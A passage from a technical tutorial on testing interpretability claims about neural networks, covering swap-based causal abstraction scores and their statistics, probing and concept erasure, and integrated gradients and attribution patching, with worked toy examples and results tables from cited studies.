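A measure based only on the final answer also discards the size of the effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) instead measure the change in the log odds of one answer over another. In their example, a small Qwen model completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". Swapping a single direction found by DAS moved the log odds about three times as far as replacing the entire input. IIA can hide this excess because it counts a swap that barely produces the predicted answer the same as one that moves the log odds much too far. They recommend comparing every learned swap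 with a swap of the whole representation at the same place, which requires no training.

The distribution over interventions can matter even more. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and built simplified versions that keep only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each simplified version serves as a high-level model. In each test, every kept unit had a fixed probability of receiving its activation from a second image, and Asiaee compared the digits the two networks then predicted.

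| Simplified network with 256 units | Agreement, swap probability 0.1 | Agreement, swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merges units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeps random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three simplified networks score very well when about a tenth of the units are swapped and poorly when half are. Neither column is the correct one. A mild swap probably leaves the predicted digit unchanged in most cases, so pairs where the swap has little effect may inflate those scores. Swapping half the units mixes two images into a state that ordinary inputs may never produce, so a failure there may be weak evidence about normal behaviour. The similarity measure also mattered at this higher swap probability. In one comparison, agreement was 0.674 when Asiaee compared only the predicted digits and 0.578 when he compared the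 predicted probabilities with a capped measure of divergence. At swap probabilities of 0.2 or less, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead replaces activations in ways that should leave the network's output unchanged if the explanation is right. For a connection that is relevant under the explanation, the replacement comes from a random input that gives the corresponding high-level variable the same value. For an irrelevant connection, it can come from any random input. In the adding network with base input (1, 2, 3), the replacement for h1 could come from (3, 0, 7), because S is 3 for both, while the replacement for h2 could come from any input. The output should remain 6. The procedure works backwards through the network, and the score is the share of the network's performance that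 remains. Scrubbing tests unmapped units more strictly than a basic swap test does, because it randomises them rather than leaving them unchanged. But it never changes a variable in the high-level model, so, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that interventions on the two models correspond. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters everywhere also passes automatically, because the only permitted replacements are activations from the same input.

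### How many swaps are enough

C+ has 1,000 inputs, so a computer can check all million ordered pairs. A language model has far too many inputs for this, so researchers test a sample of pairs. The IIA of a sample is an estimate, and its error depends on the number of swaps.

If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true value. This margin is 1.9 percentage points for 5,000 swaps, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

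Researchers often check the score as results come in and stop when it looks good enough. This invalidates the guarantee, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value at once. A researcher can then check the score after every swap and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with less for each later one. This widens the margin after 5,000 swaps from 1.9 points to 4.6.

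A second version uses the variation in the results to get narrower intervals. For each candidate value of the true score, it tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. It rules out the value if the stake grows to 20 times its original size, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the value is correct. When nearly all swaps succeed, it rules out low values quickly. For the simplified digit network that keeps the most variable units, this version needed 64 samples to establish at least 90% agreement at the lower swap probability, compared with 1,141 for the simple version.

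Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The candidate explanations were sets of 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each test ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored those heads' activations from the original sentence, and measured how much of the lost preference for "Mary" this recovered. This tests the heads' effect without a high-level model, but the statistics are the same. The average recovery for every set was between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 samples, the margin was about 7 points with the simple intervals and 0.5 points with the betting ones.

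The choice of confidence interval can determine whether we can tell two explanations apart. With half the units swapped, the digit network with merged units disagreed with the original 3.3 points less often than the one with random units. The simple method's margin of error for this difference was 6.7 points, so the two could have been equally good. The betting method's margin was 1.6 points, which supports a real difference.

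The guarantee also holds when a researcher deliberately looks for failures. The researcher mixes random swaps with swaps that seem likely to fail, then weights each result to correct for how often the procedure chose that type of swap. The weights keep the target the same, so the search doesn't bias the score. But the best failure-seeking method needed more samples than random sampling. To show that a poor explanation was below 70% agreement, it needed a median of 118 samples, compared with 88. To show that a borderline explanation was above 90%, it needed 3,800, compared with 1,217. These medians come from only five runs each, but they give little reason to expect targeted sampling to be faster. Its main use is to find failures that a person can inspect.

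A search over many locations turns up some good matches by luck, so the interval for the best-scoring location is too optimistic. One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of locations. For a search as large as the 154 sets of experiments on BERT, this lowers the permitted chance of error for each one from 5% to about 0.03%. It is simpler to choose the location with one set of inputs and score it with another. The same precaution applies to DAS.

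As Asiaee says, these statistics estimate a chosen score for a chosen distribution of inputs and interventions, but they don't establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

### Results depend on the choice of inputs

Researchers must also choose which inputs to sample from. In their 2021 work on BERT, Geiger and colleagues used only examples the network classified correctly. This makes sense if the goal is to explain how the network succeeds, but the result can't explain the network's mistakes.

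Even for one task, different inputs can lead to different explanations. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* using circuits, in this case the 5% of a model's connections that contribute most to its behaviour on a dataset. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, without changing the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models, then tested it on other variants. The score is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit.

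Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked in both directions. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. Some drops were large. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

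Rai and colleagues also mixed this box task with addition in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so you can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. You can tell from its connections, of which 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only the good scores might look for a single algorithm that explains the whole circuit, which may not exist.

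The evidence for several mechanisms within a single task is weaker. Each circuit keeps only the 5% of connections that matter most for its own dataset, so it can fail on another dataset even if the underlying mechanisms overlap heavily. Pairs that worked in only one direction shared about as many connections as pairs that worked in both (a median overlap of 0.55 and 0.54). Only the 7 pairs that failed in both directions had a lower overlap, at 0.45. All nine comparisons on a sequence-completion task worked in both directions, so variation in the inputs doesn't always matter.

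An average IIA can hide differences between inputs, as an average score for a circuit can, although circuits are not high-level models. A researcher can check for this by scoring each type of input separately and testing the alignment on types that weren't used to find it.

### What to report about a test

A score is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the choices behind it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims about networks should also state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the experiment supports the claim. They borrow this norm from economics, where researchers who make causal claims have to explain why their data can support them.

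For DAS, one such assumption is that training the rotation finds an alignment that already exists in the network. A high IIA doesn't establish this, because the optimiser could have found a spurious alignment that merely produces the right outputs. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding none in a larger set of 30 papers, but this is much weaker evidence, because the two people classifying those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time. The audit is too small and selective to show how common the omission is, but the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers omit them.

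Lin and Liu's proposals and Asiaee's checklist, together with the problems above, suggest that a report of a swap test should state:

- **The hypothesis:** the high-level model, the alignment, and how many other models and locations the researcher tried.
- **The inputs:** where they came from, which ones the researcher excluded, and whether the same inputs helped to find the alignment.
- **The swaps:** how the researcher chose the pairs, how many variables changed at once, and what share of the pairs were impactful.
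- **The score:** success rates for impactful and other pairs, the score of a network that doesn't respond to swaps, and the effect of swapping the whole representation.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval, the rule for stopping, and any correction for searching many locations.
- **The assumptions:** why each one is plausible, what result would count against it, and what would remain of the conclusion if it were false.

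If DAS finds a direction with a high IIA and the assumption about training holds, a researcher can say that the network computes and uses the variable. If the assumption fails, the result shows only that someone can control the network's output by changing that direction.

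## Test whether the network uses what a probe finds

With suitable controls, a probe's accuracy can support the claim that a concept can be read from a representation. Testing whether the network uses the concept from that representation requires an intervention.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe on one layer predicts the refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both this layer's activations and the refusal. Papers often don't separate these two claims. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. That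 figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use only to mean "can be decoded from", so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

### A perfect probe on a unit that does nothing

Geiger and colleagues built the second adding network, with output weights (0, 1, 0), to show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. Its h1 still holds x + y, but its output is just h2, which holds x + y + z.

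A probe can copy h1's activation and get the right sum for all 1,000 inputs. No control task could expose a fault in this probe, because h1 does contain the sum.

Aligning S in C+ with h1 gives an IIA of 6.7%, the score of any correct adding network that doesn't respond to the swap. We can work out this figure by hand. For any base (x, y, z) and source (x′, y′, z′), C+ outputs x′ + y′ + z after the swap and the network outputs x + y + z. They agree only when the two sums happen to be equal. Of the 100 possible pairs of first digits, one adds up to 0, two add up to 1, and so on up to ten that add up to 9, after which the counts fall back to one pair for 18. If all digits are equally likely, the chance of equal sums is

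(1² + 2² + … + 9² + 10² + 9² + … + 2² + 1²) / 100² = 670 / 10,000 = 6.7%.

These are exactly the pairs for which C+ predicts no change, so the success rate on impactful pairs is 0%.

The network does use x and y, since h2 contains both, but the swaps show that it doesn't get their sum from h1. The same applies to h3, which holds z perfectly but also has no effect.

Trained networks also keep information that their task doesn't require, as the experiment on verb tense suggested. Ravichander and colleagues found the same in a controlled toy task. Each network read two strings of letters and judged whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information and did the task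 just as well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep it.

### Erase the concept and measure the damage

One way to test for use is to delete whatever the probe finds. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, replace each representation h with h − (w·h)w. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so it can't tell the inputs apart.
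3. Train a new probe on what remains. It often succeeds, because other directions carry information about the concept too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

The nullspace in the name is the set of representations for which the probe's weighted sums are all zero. If the concept has several labels, each round removes several directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the resulting vectors still reached 85.0%. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers of a network may still use what remains, because they are not restricted to linear operations.

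Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses six properties of words. They erased one property at a time from the representations that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

The experiment includes two controls. One removes the same number of directions at random, since any large change to a representation may reduce accuracy. The other restores the erased property by attaching the correct label to each representation and retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

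| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
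| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property reduced BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The result for phrases applies only to BERT's last step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

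The result for grammatical role is among the weakest, although it looks the most dramatic. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, leaving only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average representation of words with that label and the average of all other words. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already reported that a single such projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the space less. LEACE also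 uses the labels to choose its directions, and it provably removes all linear information about the concept.

The table shows BERT's word accuracy after each erasure, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Property erased | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
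| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, that is no evidence that the network uses those two properties. The other two methods support the conclusion that all three properties matter, but the effects are smaller. Erasing grammatical role lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points with these methods, compared with 87 points with INLP.

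The random control is also lenient. Directions that separate the labels probably carry more of the variation between words than random directions do, so removing them could hurt performance more even if BERT did not use the labels. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions with the same variance. The other control has two weaknesses. The correct labels may be more accurate than the label information BERT had encoded, and the retrained layer can learn to make up for other losses.

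Erasure can remove more than the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a set-up designed to make it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the concept's own features. The probe still gave some weight to other features, so erasure would damage those too.

Erasure can also leave behind information that a linear probe can recover. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among the nurses in it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found this kind of leak after LEACE. Both of the study's audits passed, but the conditional score for recovering the attribute was 0.771, where 0.5 is chance.

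### Erasure as a three-variable model

Geiger and colleagues showed in 2025 that erasure is itself a simple test of causal abstraction. The high-level model has three variables:

- X is the input.
- Z is 1 if the researcher has erased the concept and 0 otherwise.
- Y is the output. When Z = 0, it is the network's ordinary output. When Z = 1, it is a degraded output that the researcher specifies for the inputs that depend on the concept, and the ordinary output for all other inputs.

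The model is an abstraction of the network if the real erasure produces exactly these outputs. This is a stricter standard than a fall in accuracy, because the researcher must specify which outputs should get worse and how, and all other outputs must stay the same.

The original adding network outputs h1 + h3. Erasing h1 by replacing it with its average value, 9, changes the output to 9 + z. Accuracy falls from 100% to 10%, the share of inputs whose first two digits add up to 9. A three-variable model with Y = 9 + z when Z = 1 is a perfect abstraction. The same erasure changes nothing in the network with output weights (0, 1, 0), so erasure can distinguish the two networks.

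However, the three-variable model has no variable for the sum. It shows that the network needs something in h1, but not what happens when the sum is 3 or 12. It would fit just as well if the erased part held x and y in two separate units. Geiger and colleagues conclude that erasure can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. To find out how, the researcher has to set the concept to particular values and compare the network's outputs with those of a model like C+.

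### Swap along the probe's direction

A linear probe also picks out a part of the representation to swap. Geiger and colleagues split the representation into the directions that the probe reads and everything at right angles to them. The DAS swap formula, b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), still applies, but the rows of R come from the probe instead of from training on swaps.

INLP's projection uses the same formula but sets the source's coordinates, Rs, to zero. This matters because a real input produced Rs, while zero may be a value that no real input produces.

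Whether such a swap works can depend on how the researcher trained the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared two ways of fitting a probe that predicts a number. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, by an amount λ. If we choose coordinates in which the activations are uncorrelated, the weight on each direction is

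weight = covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose direction A has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1 with the concept, while direction B has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.1 for A and 10 for B, so its weight vector points almost entirely along B. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.099 and 0.010, and the vector points mostly along A. Inputs barely differ along B, so swapping their values along B barely changes the representation. B's small covariance with the concept may also be due to chance in the sample.

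Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using people born in the twentieth century. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. They swapped the activations along one direction between two people's prompts. Reading error is the squared error in predicting the birth year, scaled so that always guessing the average scores 1. Swap error is the squared difference, in decades, between the model's prediction after the swap and the source person's decade of birth.

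| Direction | Reading error | Swap error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 |
| No swap | – | 13.7 |

The directions that predict the birth year better work worse in swaps. Swapping the best predictor has no effect. Even DAS, which finds the direction that works best in swaps, has a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 for no swap at all.

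Emneby and colleagues scored every direction on the same data they fitted it to. With 8,000 people and 4,096 activations, the least-squares probe is probably less accurate on new names. But sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in a small transformer where they could use every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. In that transformer, the least-squares directions were almost at right angles to the ones DAS found, and the ridge probe cut the error after intervention from 0.214 to 0.002.

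A failed swap along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the network ignores the concept, because the probe may have found a poor direction for a concept the network does use. Before drawing a negative conclusion, it makes sense to try ridge probes with several regularization strengths and a direction trained with DAS.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The features that a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that most affected a model's choice between "True" and "False", and intervening directly on the two sets had different effects. Testing whether a model uses the features a probe finds therefore still requires intervening on them.

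### Collateral damage to other concepts

An intervention on one concept can also change others. If the output then changes, the researcher can't be sure which concept was responsible.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this damage in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited BERT's representation of the blank to change or erase the subject's number (singular or plural), then used separately trained probes to measure the edit's completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the subject's number. Selectivity, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, is how well the edit preserved the other noun's number. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either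 is low.

The table gives the scores at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the representation to the opposite value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts the activations until an MLP probe predicts the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
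| RLACE | Erases the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM did best of three similar methods based on MLP probes. All of the methods, including AlterRep, disturbed the other noun's number, and stronger settings generally increased completeness but did more damage. Methods based on MLP probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12.

INLP and AlterRep use the same kind of probes, but INLP erases the representation's components along the directions those probes use, while AlterRep moves the representation to the other side of each probe's boundary. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because its goal makes little sense here. We can turn "boy" into "boys", but English has no version of the word without grammatical number, so no real input shows what an erased representation should look like. The probes used for scoring weren't trained on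 erased representations either, so part of erasure's low score may be a problem with the measurement.

A deeper problem is that the interventions are built from some probes and scored with others. A scoring probe might read a direction that BERT ignores, like h1 in the network with output weights (0, 1, 0), and would then detect a change that doesn't affect BERT. The more reliable methods generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, which is somewhat reassuring. The selectivity score also covers only one other concept, so it measures the damage incompletely. RAVEL, a benchmark for swaps, applies a broadly similar test to facts about the same entity.

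In a swap experiment, the researcher can check the outputs for unintended changes. If a swap is supposed to change only whether the subject is singular or plural, it should turn "locks" into "lock", not "opened".

### Backup copies can hide real use

A swap can fail even if the researcher has found the right concept and a good direction, because the network may store the concept in more than one place, as the network that takes a majority of three answers does. If an adding network stored x + y in three units and used the majority value, swapping any one unit would give an IIA of 6.7%, the same as for the network that ignores h1. But swapping any two of the units together, using the same source, would always succeed.

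Other backups might operate only when something has gone wrong. Suppose instead that a network normally outputs h1 + z, but uses a second copy of x + y whenever h1 is zero. If a researcher erases h1 by setting it to zero, the second copy takes over and the output stays the same. The network then appears not to use h1, though it does for 99% of inputs. Swaps fail only when the source's sum is zero and the base's isn't, which happens for 0.99% of pairs, so the IIA is 99%. Another reason to prefer swaps to erasure is that a swap inserts a value that occurs in normal operation, which makes it less likely to set off a backup.

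Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem as confusing sufficiency with necessity. A successful swap shows that changing one part is enough to change the output, but not that the network would fail without that part, since another pathway might produce the same behaviour. Lin and Liu write that researchers who replace activations usually assume, without saying so, that the network has no dormant parallel circuits. For studies that combine probing with erasure, they list three more assumptions: that the concept is concentrated in a small part of the network, that the erasure removes all of it, and that the measured behaviour reflects the concept.

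Probes can help because they find copies of a concept whether or not any one copy matters by itself. A researcher can swap a candidate location together with the other places where a probe finds the same concept. If the joint swap succeeds where each single swap failed, each copy was probably masking the effect of swapping the others. But a larger swap may also transfer other information. If it transfers z along with x + y, the right prediction is the source's whole sum, x′ + y′ + z′, and a match is no longer specific evidence about S.

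### When decodability is enough

None of this counts against a probe used only to read a concept. Suppose an organisation shares its network's representations and wants to know whether a recipient could extract a person's gender from them. Whether the original network used that information doesn't matter. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about representations intended for reuse on a new task.

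Monitoring is another such use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that separates true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and works best in the early to middle layers. An operator could use it to filter out falsehoods. For that purpose, the classifier has to be accurate on the inputs it will receive, but the direction it uses doesn't need to have a causal role in the model. If the classifier relies on something that merely accompanies truth in its training data, it may fail on inputs where that correlation doesn't hold. Joshi and colleagues cite several cases of probes failing on new kinds of data.

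*Understanding Large Language Models* also draws the stronger conclusion that a model which answers wrongly has sometimes already determined the truth in its earlier layers. The classifier's success makes this plausible, but the activations might instead reflect something correlated with truth, such as how familiar a statement is. Showing that the model has a representation of truth that it can act on would require an intervention.

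A negative result from a probe can also be informative. Elazar and colleagues treat successful probing as a precondition for their test because a network can't use information that isn't there. This argument depends on the choice of probe, since a linear probe can miss information that an MLP probe finds, as happened with gender after 35 rounds of INLP.

Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, because it generally doesn't explain how a network works. But probes still help researchers decide where to intervene, and they take little compute. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses both probes and interventions. Its ridge probes recovered a running count and the position in the sequence from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, explaining 99.98% of the variance. The paper treats this only as evidence that the information was available.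 It then replaced activations in Qwen and found that a learned subspace restored the model's predictions far better than random subspaces did.

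## Test what a feature attribution says

A feature attribution score, unlike a probe's accuracy, often summarises a set of interventions. To interpret the score, a researcher has to know which interventions it summarises and what information a single number omits.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so it can mislead when the change of interest is large. Suppose a network outputs the activation of a unit h, capped at 5. When h is 7, a tiny change in h doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. But setting h to zero would lower the output from 5 to 0.

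Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, a reference value that usually represents the feature's absence, and averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the actual value. In this example, the baseline is zero, and the gradient is 1 until h reaches 5 and zero from 5 to 7, so the average is 5/7. The method then multiplies this average by the distance from the baseline to the actual value, 7, which gives a score of 5.

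For a list of values x with baseline b and a network output F, the score of the ith value is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the values move together in a straight line from the baseline to x. In practice, a computer calculates the gradient at perhaps 10 or 50 points on the line and averages the results.

Integrated gradients satisfies the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the real output and the baseline output. The scores therefore depend on the baseline. If the baseline for h were 6 instead of zero, h's score would be zero, because the output is 5 at both ends of the path.

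Geiger and colleagues point out that this formula has a clear causal meaning. At each point on the path, the gradient is the effect of raising one value slightly while holding the others fixed, divided by the size of the increase. Integrated gradients averages these small interventions and multiplies the average by the total distance. One weakness is that most of the interventions start from a blend of the baseline and the real values that the network may never produce on a real input.

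### Equal scores for units with different roles

To show what a single score leaves out, Geiger and colleagues built a network that adds four digits, a, b, c and d:

- h1 = a + b
- h2 = c + d
- output = h1 + h2

A third hidden unit is always zero. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), the other two each have an activation of 7, and the output is 14. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each of these two units a score of 7, half of the total. But they combine different digits, and a swap with the source input (0, 1, 9, 9) reveals the difference.

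| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the base input (3, 4, 5, 2) | 7 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients score | 7 | 7 |
| Activation on the source input (0, 1, 9, 9) | 1 | 18 |
| Output after swapping this unit | 8 | 25 |

Suppose the high-level model has a variable S = a + b and outputs S + c + d. Swapping S gives 0 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. The network also outputs 8 if we align S with h1, but not if we align it with h2.

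Both units have an average score of 9 over all 10,000 inputs, so averaging the scores doesn't distinguish them. On the single input (0, 1, 9, 9), however, the scores are 1 and 18, and by comparing scores on enough inputs, a researcher could work out that h1's score is always a + b. This would be better evidence than a probe on h1's activations, because a unit that doesn't affect the output gets a score of zero.

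Another option is to divide each unit's score among the inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of integrated gradients called conductance, which measures how much of each input's contribution passes through a given unit. In the four-digit network, h1's score of 7 divides into 3, 4, 0 and 0, and h2's into 0, 0, 5 and 2. These lists show which digits each unit uses, but not always how it combines them. For the digits 2 and 2, a unit that adds and a unit that multiplies both have an activation of 4, which conductance divides into 2 and 2. Swapping in each unit's activation for 3 and 3 distinguishes them, because the adding unit rises to 6 and the multiplying unit to 9.

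### Calculating a swap with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients can also give the exact result of a swap, as Geiger and colleagues showed in 2025. The baseline just has to be the activations that the source input produces. By completeness, the scores of the swapped units then add up to the difference between the original output and the output after the swap, so

output after the swap = original output − sum of the swapped units' scores.

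In the four-digit network, if the base is (3, 4, 5, 2) and the source is (1, 1, 5, 2), the swap lowers h1 from 7 to 2. The gradient is 1 everywhere on this path, so h1's score is 5, and the formula predicts an output of 14 − 5 = 9. Performing the swap gives the same result, 2 + 7 = 9. With a baseline of zero, h1's score was 7, which correctly predicts an output of 7 if we set h1 to zero. The two scores differ because they describe different interventions.

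This is an inefficient way to calculate a swap. Once the researcher has recorded the source's activations, a real swap takes one run of the network, while the integral needs a gradient at every point on the path. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how the two methods are related.

It also works only if the path changes the unit's activation directly and keeps the rest of the base input fixed. Arora and colleagues call this version IG-activations. Conductance moves the whole input from the baseline to its real value, so other units change at the same time. A third version, IG-inputs, also moves the whole input but averages the gradients before multiplying by the unit's total change. This matches conductance only if the unit changes at a steady rate along the path. Arora and colleagues note that these adaptations to internal units may not satisfy the original method's axioms. A paper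 that reports "integrated gradients" for internal units should therefore state the version and the baseline.

### Estimating swaps from a single gradient

A language model can have thousands of components to test, and each real swap takes a separate run. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. For each component,

estimated effect = gradient at the base × (source activation − base activation).

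This is exact if the gradient stays the same between the two activations, as in the four-digit network. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. The table shows three possible outputs for a network with one unit, h, when a swap lowers h from 7 to 2.

| Output | Real effect of the swap | Estimate from one gradient | Estimate with curvature correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| h² | −45 | −70 | −45 |
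| h, but never more than 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposed the correction in the last column. It adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and H contains the second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes near the base. The correction is exact for h² because the second derivative is constant. It does nothing for the capped output, which is flat near h = 7, so the derivatives there don't reflect the slope that begins at 5. Dividing the swap into several steps and correcting each one is more reliable but takes more computation.

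Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the swap. The curvature of the swapped component itself had almost no correlation with the relevant curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), and corrections based on it made the estimates worse. The next table gives the error rates for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the name task, GPT-2 had to continue a sentence with "Mary".

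| Model and task | One gradient (%) | Corrected (%) | Corrected in five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction helps a lot with names in two of the models, but very little with facts. Integrated gradients with 10 points did no better on facts in Pythia, with an error of 63.9%. One possible reason is that Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random one in the factual tasks, which could produce large changes in activation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of replacement led to an error of only 19.5% when Llama-3.1-8B compared numbers.

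Even with errors of this size, a single gradient can be good enough for a shortlist. On the name task in GPT-2, it found 19 of the 20 attention heads that real swaps ranked highest. But it underestimated the effect of one head, which responds to repeated words, by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction, relative to the original estimate, as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) suggests using a few real swaps to correct the other estimates. This makes sense if a few components account for most of the error, and in the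 paper's test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of it.

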